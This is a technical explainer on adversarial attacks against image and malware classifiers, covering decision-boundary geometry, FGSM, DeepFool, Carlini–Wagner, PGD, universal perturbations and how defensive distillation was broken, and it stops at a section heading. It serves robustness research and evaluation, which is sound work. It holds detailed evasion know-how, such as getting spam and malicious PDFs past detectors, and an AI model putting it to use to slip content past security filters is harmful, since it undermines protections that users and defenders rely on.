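# Adversarial attacks that exploit decision boundaries, and adaptive attacks on defences

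## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors and networks that name the object in a photograph. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for an input that it gets wrong even though the input barely differs from one it gets right. Most research on attacks uses image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a typical case, in which a neural network labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after noise too faint to see is added. Researchers have proposed many defences against such inputs, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most of the published ones to be wrong. The reasons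 lie partly in geometry and partly in how security claims are tested.

A neural network classifier turns the input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) into one score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the largest logit. If a photograph gets logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 0.5 for horse, the label is "cat", narrowly ahead of "dog". Networks usually then convert the logits into probabilities, but the label stays the same because the conversion keeps their order.

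As the pixels change, the logits vary continuously, but the label stays the same until it switches abruptly. The inputs that share a label make up that class's decision region, and the regions meet at the decision boundary. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary as the set of points that have inputs with different predicted classes arbitrarily close to them. The boundary between classes i and j consists of the points where their logits tie for the largest. If cat and dog tie at 2 while horse is at 5, the point is not on the cat–dog boundary, because the label is "horse" on every side. Some works, including *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), omit the condition that the tied logits be the largest and state only that they are equal.

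An input's margin is its distance, in input space, to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. An input with a larger logit margin does not always have a larger margin.

The length of a change depends on the norm used to measure it, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is known. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. Images store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual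 L-infinity budget is 8/255. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values, and the attacker may move each value up or down by as much as eight steps, about 3% of the range. If all of them move by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74.

An adversarial example for an input x with correct label y is an input x′ that lies within the perturbation budget, epsilon, of x but receives a label other than y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, researchers who propose attacks mostly run targeted ones and researchers who propose defences mostly test against untargeted ones. The definition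 assumes that changes this small do not alter the true class.

### A linear example

The simplest case has two input values and two classes. The score is s(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and the label is A where the score is positive and B where it is negative. (Equivalently, A has the logit s(x) and B has the logit 0.) At x = (3, 1) the score is 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, so the label is A. The decision boundary is the straight line where the score is zero.

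An attacker who wants to lower the score needs the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input value increases. For a linear score, the gradient is w at every point, so a small increase in the first value raises the score by three times as much, and a small increase in the second raises it by four times as much. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights on fixed data, whereas an attack, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, uses them to change the input while the weights stay fixed.

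Under the L2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary runs directly opposite the gradient. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the early literature, gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary of a linear classifier as −s(x)w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of w. Here ‖w‖ is 5, so the change is −(8/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28). This moves x to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is exactly zero and the two classes tie. The length of the change, 8/5 = 1.6, is the L2 margin of x. Slightly past the boundary, at (2.03, −0.29), the score is −0.07 and the label is B.

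The nearest boundary point is different under the L-infinity norm. If each value may move by at most epsilon, the attacker does best to move every value by the full epsilon, in whichever direction lowers the score. Mądry and colleagues show that the score then shifts by epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That sum is 7 here, so reducing a score of 8 to zero takes an epsilon of 8/7, about 1.14, which is the L-infinity margin. This attack reaches the boundary at about (1.86, −0.14). That point is slightly farther away in L2 than the nearest one (1.62 against 1.6), but reaching the L2-nearest point means moving the second value by 1.28, which is more than the L-infinity margin.

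Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score at x to 80 but leaves the boundary and both margins unchanged. A defender who judged by the score alone would see a tenfold improvement, even though the classifier is no harder to attack.

The same arithmetic suggests why invisible changes to an image can greatly change its score. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 input values, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker changes each value by 8/255 and matches the sign of each change to its weight, the score shifts by about 9.6. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.17. Mądry and colleagues describe experiments that found a similar contrast in real networks, where random noise seldom produced an adversarial example but a step in a calculated direction often did. They present near-linear behaviour as one hypothesis for why deep networks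 have adversarial examples. The decision boundaries of deep networks are curved, and no simple formula like the ones above gives their margins.

### Threat models and levels of access

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one the claim that a classifier is robust is either unfalsifiable or trivially false (an attacker who may repaint the whole picture can change the label). The attacker's goal may be narrower than causing any mistake. For example, defenders of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

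An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a norm and a limit, epsilon, on the size of the change measured in that norm. Real attackers face no such limit. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a program as necessary so long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited picture of real threats, but defend them on the grounds that they make robustness well defined and that a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. The converse does not hold, so a good result at an epsilon of 8/255 is little evidence that a classifier can recognise a road sign with a sticker on it.

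Knowledge comes in three main levels, and the linear example shows what each is worth.

- *Weights.* In a white-box attack the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, and can compute (2.04, −0.28) directly.
- *Scores.* Someone who can only submit inputs and read the scores can estimate the gradient. Queries at (3, 1), (3.1, 1) and (3, 1.1) return 8, 8.3 and 8.4. Dividing the two increases by 0.1 gives (3, 4).
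- *Labels only.* In a decision-based attack the same three queries all return A and reveal no direction. But if the attacker has some input with label B, such as (0, 0), repeated halving of the line between it and x locates the place where the label flips, at about (1.15, 0.38). That point is 1.95 away from x, so the attacker must still search along the boundary to get down towards 1.6.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks as "black-box" when the attacker has only query access, whether the model returns scores or labels, and as "grey-box" when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box tests cover the worst case, in which the attacker has full knowledge. A defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands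 one who knows less, whereas a defence tested only against label queries may fail as soon as the weights leak.

### How far the boundary is, and whether it lies within a budget

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong label, to find how far the input is from the decision boundary. A fixed-budget attack tests only whether the boundary is closer than epsilon. It keeps the change within epsilon and increases a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, until the label is wrong or the attacker gives up. In the lecture slides *Adversarial Attack*, Chan (2020) calls these minimum-distance and maximum-loss attacks.

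For the linear classifier, the two tasks reduce to one calculation. Chan (2020) derives in a later lecture that a change within an L2 budget can lower the score by at most the budget times ‖w‖. A budget of 1 can lower the score from 8 to 3, which leaves the label the same, and a budget of 2 can lower it to −2. The label changes at a budget of 1.6, which is the margin. On a neural network the two tasks differ, and *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, describes the minimum-norm problem as the harder one. The attacker has to make the label wrong and also keep the change as small as possible, and the condition "the label is wrong" switches abruptly from false to true, so it provides no gradient to follow.

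The usual summary of a fixed-budget test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. It can be far below ordinary accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues used as a starting point, partly trained in the ordinary way, labelled 85% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Minimum-norm attacks give a distance for every test input, so one can count how many distances exceed any given epsilon and draw what Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the robustness–perturbation curve.

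An attack may miss the nearest adversarial example and find one farther away, as the label-only search did when it stopped at 1.95 instead of 1.6. Measured distances are therefore upper bounds on the margin. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is likewise an upper estimate of the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it.

### Adaptive attacks and the burden of proof

Suppose a defender replaces the linear classifier's score with +1 where it is positive and −1 where it is negative. The output is now flat around x, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never leaves (3, 1). The defender can report that the attack failed. But the defence changes no labels, so the margin is still 1.6. An attacker who has read a description of the defence can use the original score instead and cross the decision boundary in one step.

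The defender's trick is a case of gradient masking. An attacker can respond with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues stress that this differs from running well-known attacks with their default settings. Those attacks were built and tuned against earlier defences, and may well work badly on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

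The practice of assuming the attacker knows this much comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second, a cipher must not require secrecy and must cause no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A key is shorter than a widely used design and easier to replace after a leak.

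Carlini and colleagues also allow the defender of a classifier to keep a small secret, like a key, if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

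Attacks can disprove a claim of robustness but cannot prove it. A classifier is robust if no adversarial example exists within the budget, so a single counterexample refutes the claim. For example, the point (2.03, −0.29) refutes the claim that x keeps its label under every L2 change up to 2, however many other attempts failed. To refute a claim about robust accuracy, say 60% at 8/255, an attack has to succeed on enough test inputs to bring accuracy below 60%, but one such attack is enough. The counterexamples must also respect the stated threat model. If a defence claims robustness only to L2 changes up to 1.5, adversarial examples that are small in L-infinity but exceed that L2 limit are worth publishing, but Carlini and colleagues would not count them as a break.

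A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because the search may have stopped too early, followed a useless gradient, or contained a bug. Random trials are even weaker evidence. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Scionis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in current benchmarks, where high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the figure alone doesn't show which. A proof would settle the question. The formula for the linear classifier provides one, since it guarantees that no L2 change shorter than 1.6 alters the label of x, and methods exist to prove a certified radius of this kind for some neural networks. Without a proof, the case for a defence consists of failed attacks, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask its inventors to try as hard as they can to break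 it once it is finished.

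## 2013 to 2017: attacks that follow the gradient across the boundary

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam emails past linear filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. The filter gave each word a weight, so the attacker changed the words with the largest weights first. This is the gradient attack from the linear example, applied to words instead of pixels. Defenders responded by spreading the weights more evenly, which forced spammers to change more words. Some also hoped that classifiers with curved boundaries would be harder to evade.

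### Two discoveries in 2013

For a short time the evidence supported that hope. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files using a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. They used an RBF kernel, which lets the boundary curve. The most aggressive evasion they could think of fooled the detector on only 0.025% of malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but supposed that an attacker could not easily invert the kernel's nonlinear transformation. Biggio and Roli attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for a nonlinear one.

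However curved the boundary is, the gradient of the detector's score at a given file shows which small changes lower the score fastest. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues (published in 2013 and posted online in 2017), turned this into an attack that lowers the score step by step within a limit on the total change. Against PDF detectors, the attack only adds content, because deleting parts of a malicious file might break it. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords got files past a linear support vector machine, and support vector machines with curved boundaries and neural networks failed as well. The search can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the score but the detector still catches the file, so Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective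 that steers the search away from such points.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that earlier attacks worked only on linear classifiers or on classifiers with at least one convex decision region. The new attack worked on any classifier whose score had a gradient. An attacker without access to the real score could collect similar files, train a surrogate classifier on them and attack the surrogate. Most of the resulting files also evaded the real detector, which makes this an early transfer attack.

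Christian Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a similar method later the same year, with no attacker in mind. They wanted to know what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. Biggio and Roli report that they expected to see the background change, or the shape of the object. Instead the changes were almost invisible. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the attack as minimising

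c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, t)

while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Here r is the change, t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and L is a loss that gets smaller as the network becomes more confident in t. The constant c sets the price of a longer change. The attack solves the problem for a series of values of c, with a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS, to find a short change that still produces t.

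Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, and his slides show how odd the results looked at the time. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) lists figures for MNIST, a data set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.063 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51%. The networks did well on images held out from training, so ordinary over-fitting could not explain the failures. The same altered images also fooled networks with other designs or other training data, so the failures were not specific to one training run.

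Shalizi guessed that the networks were doing what their designers had asked of them. Training rewards correct labels on images like those in the sample, but even ten million images leave wide gaps around each one, where the training objective doesn't require continuity. David Choi, who was in the audience, wondered whether any classifier in very many dimensions would have most of its inputs close to some boundary. The slides also include the remark "Someone should try this for a support vector machine", an experiment Biggio and colleagues had published the year before.

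### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, which many readers had thought were peculiar to deep networks. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A network's individual units are nonlinear, but engineers choose and train them to operate mostly where their response is linear, because training gradients shrink elsewhere.

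A linear score shifts much more when the sign of each input change matches the sign of its weight than when the signs are random. With n input values, weights of m or −m, and changes of size epsilon, matched changes shift the score by n·m·epsilon, and random ones typically by only √n·m·epsilon. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of size 0.01 and changes of size 8/255, the shifts are about 0.96 and 0.017.

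The ratio between the two, about 55, is the square root of 3,072 and doesn't depend on the weights or the budget. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in larger data sets, it is about 388. If the score is the cat logit minus the dog logit, and "cat" leads by 4.1 to 3.9, random noise at this budget will almost never close the gap of 0.2. Aligned changes close it at an epsilon of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

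The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies the same recipe to a real network:

x′ = x + epsilon · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack moves every pixel by the full epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss, then clips any value that has left the permitted range. If the loss were linear, no other change within the L-infinity budget would raise it more. FGSM needs a single gradient calculation, whereas the L-BFGS attack solves a series of optimisation problems. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that FGSM cut one MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The budget there was large, at 0.3, or nearly a third of the way from black to white.

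Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as support for their linear explanation, since they had derived the attack from it. Later measurements support the explanation only close to the original image. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land near the examples that slower attacks find. As the budget grows, the best directions align less with the gradient at the starting point, and some even point partly against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation on piecewise linear networks, which follow one linear formula within each of many small regions. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region, but the line between them crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the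 linear explanation. The result rules out the literal form, but the network could still be close to linear along a path through many regions with similar slopes, which would be consistent with FGSM's success.

People also used FGSM to measure robustness, which it did poorly. Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7 after testing their network only against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. The network's true robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7 therefore had to be near chance.

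### DeepFool and the nearest face

FGSM takes a step of fixed length, so it may stop short of the boundary or go far beyond it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier, the formula −s(x)w/‖w‖² gives the shortest path to the boundary exactly. DeepFool treats a network as linear around the current point, applies the formula, moves, and repeats.

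With more than two classes, the attack has several boundaries to compare. For each class k other than the original one, let gₖ(x) be the logit of k minus the logit of the original class. It is negative where the original class has the higher logit and zero where the two logits are equal. One round of the attack goes as follows.

1. At the current point xᵢ, compute every gₖ and its gradient, and replace each gₖ by the linear function with the same value and gradient there. The inputs for which all these linear functions are negative form a polyhedron, a flat-sided stand-in for the decision region.
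2. Compute the distance to each face of the polyhedron, |gₖ(xᵢ)| / ‖∇gₖ(xᵢ)‖, and let l be the class with the smallest distance.
3. Step to that face by adding rᵢ = |gₗ(xᵢ)| · ∇gₗ(xᵢ) / ‖∇gₗ(xᵢ)‖².
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.

The division in the second step matters because the nearest face may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. For example, an image might have logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 0.5 for horse. If the difference between dog and cat changes slowly, with a gradient of length 0.1, the dog face is 0.2/0.1 = 2 away. If the difference between horse and cat changes quickly, with a gradient of length 4, the horse face is 3.6/4 = 0.9 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward the horse face.

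When the boundary is curved, DeepFool needs several steps and can miss the nearest boundary point. Let the score be s(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, so that the label is A outside an ellipse and B inside it, and start at (3, 1). The score there is 9 and the gradient is (6, 8), with length 10, so the first step covers 0.9 and ends at (2.46, 0.28). A linear score would be zero there, but this one is still 2.37. A second step brings it to 0.29 and a third to 0.005. The steps keep shrinking and the point never quite crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same behaviour in practice, so they stretch the total change by 2%. Here, that puts the point inside the ellipse, 1.39 from the start. The nearest boundary point, at about (1.91, 0.30), is only 1.30 from the start. DeepFool misses it because the first step follows the gradient at (3, 1), which does not point there, and later steps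 do not correct the direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest change.

On the networks of 2015 it usually needed fewer than three rounds. The original paper gives the average L2 length of the change as a fraction of the L2 length of the image:

| Network and data set | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
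| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a perturbation about a five-hundredth the length of the image vector was enough to change the predicted class. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.18 seconds for FGSM and more than 50 seconds for the L-BFGS attack.

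The L2 comparison with DeepFool makes FGSM look worse than it should. FGSM changes every pixel by the full epsilon, which is sensible under the L-infinity norm but inefficient under L2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one epsilon per data set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so images close to the boundary moved much farther than necessary. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's changes were about four or five times as large as DeepFool's in L2, but two to three times as large in L-infinity. Regardless of the norm, FGSM could not fool the network on every image in some data sets, however large epsilon became, because it moves each image along a single straight line that may never reach a region where the network misclassifies it.

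A loose measurement could also reverse a conclusion. The DeepFool team trained the CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and then measured its robustness with both attacks. DeepFool showed that the network had become less robust after the first pass through the data, while FGSM missed this loss and exaggerated the effect of the training.

### One change for many images

All of these attacks compute a new change for each image. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and other colleagues asked whether a single change could work for most images. The procedure, as Wiyatno and colleagues describe it, starts with a universal change v set to zero and goes through a set of images. If the network still labels an image correctly after v is added, a method such as DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over the boundary, and the procedure adds that change to v. If v then exceeds the size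 limit, the procedure replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. An update can make v stop working on earlier images, so the procedure may go through the set several times before v fools the network often enough.

Universal changes altered the label of up to 93.7% of ImageNet's validation images, depending on the network. They also worked well on networks other than the one used to compute them.

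The boundaries near very different images must face partly the same way, because otherwise the universal changes would have had to be far larger. Suppose the boundary near each image is flat and its direction is unrelated to the direction near other images. A fixed change of length epsilon then moves a new image only about epsilon/√n towards its boundary, where n is the number of pixel values, because the contributions of individual pixel values mostly cancel. With 150,528 pixel values, the change would have to be about 388 times as long as the typical margin. The researchers who discovered universal changes reached the same conclusion about the boundaries, and said that an attacker can exploit the correlations between their different parts.

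The shared directions depend on the network at least as much as on the images. Mopuri and colleagues later computed universal changes without any images, by searching for an input that drives the network's internal layers to extreme values. These changes were generally less effective than the originals, but they came close when the method used a little information about the data, such as the average image. The original method was clearly better only when it had many images to learn from, at least 10,000 for the ImageNet networks.

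### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Since "the label is wrong" has no gradient to follow, the L-BFGS attack used the network's training loss in its place. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner replaced the training loss with one built from the logits. For a target label t, with Z the logits of the altered image x′, it is

ℓ(x′) = max( largest other logit − Zₜ, −κ )

The first term is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t. It is positive while the attack is failing, zero on the boundary and negative once t has the highest score. The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets a floor on the loss, which stops falling once t's score is ahead by κ, so the attack gains nothing by moving the input farther past the boundary.

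The L2 version of the attack then minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′)

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by writing each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can be any real number.

The constant c needs the most careful choice because it determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. Take the linear example with a score of 8 and a gradient of length 5, with "B" as the target and κ = 0. Moving a distance r directly against the gradient gives a loss of 8 − 5r up to the boundary at r = 1.6, and zero beyond it. The attack therefore minimises r² + c(8 − 5r) up to the boundary. If c is below 0.64, the minimum is at r = 2.5c, which is short of the boundary. For any larger c, the best point is the boundary itself, because going further would lengthen the change without reducing the loss.

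The attacker does not know the 0.64 in advance. Wiyatno and colleagues describe starting c at 0.0001 and doubling it until the attack succeeds, which here happens at 0.8192, after thirteen doublings. A binary search between the last failure and the first success can then narrow c down. This helps on a real network because a large c lets the loss outweigh the length term, and the search may settle on an adversarial example farther from the original input than necessary.

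With κ = 0, the result is on the edge of the wrong region, where a very small disturbance may restore the correct label. With κ = 2, the same calculation ends at r = 2, where "B" leads by 2. Carlini and Wagner found that examples made with a higher κ were more likely to fool other networks too, which makes sense if those networks have similar boundaries in slightly different places.

Carlini and Wagner also wrote versions for two other norms. The L-infinity version penalises only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold until the attack fails. The L0 norm counts how many values change, regardless of the size of each change. It has no useful gradient, so that version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats on the remaining pixels until it finds no adversarial example. An earlier L0 attack, by Papernot and colleagues,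 searched for the most influential pair of pixels at each step. It could fool an MNIST network by altering about 4% of the pixels, but testing every pair took too much computation on ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack succeeded. In their comparisons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their attacks produced smaller changes and succeeded more often than DeepFool in L2 and FGSM in L-infinity. They also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, then a leading defence.

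### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair for FGSM is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Biggio's group had used steps of this kind against other classifiers, and Kurakin and colleagues applied them to image networks in 2016. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, projected gradient descent or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the permitted set back to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget this means clipping each value to within epsilon of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss.)

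On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 8 brightness levels and moved it 2 levels per round. A pixel pushed in one direction from its original value reaches the limit after four rounds, and further pushes that way have no effect. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel reverses. Twenty rounds are more than enough for a pixel to cross the whole permitted range and return, so an early step in a bad direction does little lasting harm, whereas DeepFool has no such chance to correct one.

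The loss of a deep network has many local peaks, so an attack that follows the gradient uphill could stop at a low one. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the peaks had nearly the same height, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

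Their own tables show what the extra computation buys. They tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD examples, always at the same budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. On the paper's MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after an attack of 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% after 100 steps from twenty starting points. So even where the peaks in the loss are of similar height, a few images that are classified correctly after one run are misclassified after another.

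The conjecture also depends on the gradient being informative. PGD fails against the earlier defence that outputs only +1 or −1, because the loss is flat around every starting point. Mądry and colleagues had measured networks whose gradients were not hidden, and they acknowledged that the loss might have isolated higher maxima that gradient methods would seldom find.

### Where the attacks stop

These attacks can all cause the same image to be mislabelled but leave it at very different distances from the boundary. In the linear example, where the score starts at 8, DeepFool moves the image 1.6 to the boundary and then 2% further, which leaves a score of −0.16. PGD with an L2 budget of 2 also crosses at 1.6 but continues to 2, where the score is −2, because its loss keeps rising past the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack can stop just past the boundary or go further, depending on κ.

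An adversarial example just past the boundary is fragile. To fool GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed images by an average of 0.0019 of their vector length. In a picture whose typical pixel value is 128, that is about a quarter of one brightness step per pixel, so saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file, which rounds each value to a whole step, could undo the attack. Later defenders also built detectors that looked for signs that an input was close to the boundary.

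Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. They trace the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying how sensitive networks are rather than testing security. A spammer gains nothing from barely getting past a filter, and will make whatever changes the situation allows to maximise the filter's confidence in the wrong label. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend attacks that maximise this confidence within a limit on the size of the change, repeated with larger and larger limits.

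Their example is the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of object. One version of the system rejected any input whose internal representation was far from those of the training images. This helped against small changes to an image, but larger changes gave a picture of a laundry detergent bottle an internal representation indistinguishable from a cup's. The system accepted the picture, although it still looked nothing like a cup. Testing only the smallest successful changes would have made the rejection rule look better than it was.

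A large change to an image may also change its true class. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled and tripled their changes to MNIST digits, some images of a 1 looked like a 7, and classifying such an image as a 7 is correct. Minimum-norm attacks mostly avoid this problem, but each may miss the nearest boundary point in its own way, as DeepFool did on the ellipse. Scionis and colleagues (2026) do not expect any single minimum-norm attack to come equally close to the true margin on every image and every network, so they run several and keep the smallest change found for each image.

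## 2016 to 2018: detectors, hidden gradients and the first adaptive attacks

Once attacks could follow the gradient across the decision boundary of almost any undefended network, one way to resist them was to remove usable gradients. Defensive distillation had this effect, although its inventors thought the tiny gradients meant that the network had become smoother and harder to fool.

### Defensive distillation

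Distillation began as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. Engineers train the small network on the probabilities that the large one produces, such as "80% seven, 20% one", instead of on labels alone. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the two networks the same size and changed how logits become probabilities. The usual softmax makes each class's probability proportional to e^z, where z is its logit. Defensive distillation uses e^(z/T) to train both networks, with a "temperature" T of up to 100, then sets T back to 1 when the second network is used.

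The results for defensive distillation looked decisive. It cut the success rate of Papernot's L0 attack, which changes a few influential pixels, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) also reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it cut FGSM's success rate on MNIST from 88% to under 1.5%.

The change of temperature explains this. During training the network divides its logits by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times as large to reach the same confidence. In use, it no longer divides them. Suppose an ordinary network gives a photograph logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 0.5 for horse, which the softmax turns into 54%, 44% and 1%. With logits of 410, 390 and 50, the probability of "dog" is about two in a billion. The probability of "horse" is about 10⁻¹⁵⁶, too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks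 usually compute with, so the computer stores zero. If "cat" had led by 2 instead of 0.2, the computer would have rounded "dog" to zero too. The gradient of the training loss depends on these probabilities and vanishes when they round to zero. But, as in the linear example, scaling up the scores does not move the decision boundary.

An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the logits by T again. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, and made two smaller changes to Papernot's attack. Against a distilled network, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing about 36 pixels in each. It succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, but they had tuned it for distilled ones.

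The full Carlini–Wagner attack avoids the problem because its loss uses the logits, and it never failed against distillation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that distillation raised the average L2 change the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.60 spread over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is still less than three brightness steps per value.

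The temperature T made no difference against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack. They found a correlation of −0.05 between T and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the original tests, raising T from 1 to 5 to 100 had cut the success rate of Papernot's attack from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. Dividing the logits by T should have restored FGSM's gradient, but FGSM still failed when Carlini and Wagner tried this, and the result remained unexplained. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that some attacks older and simpler than Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation.

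### Gradient masking and attacks through another model

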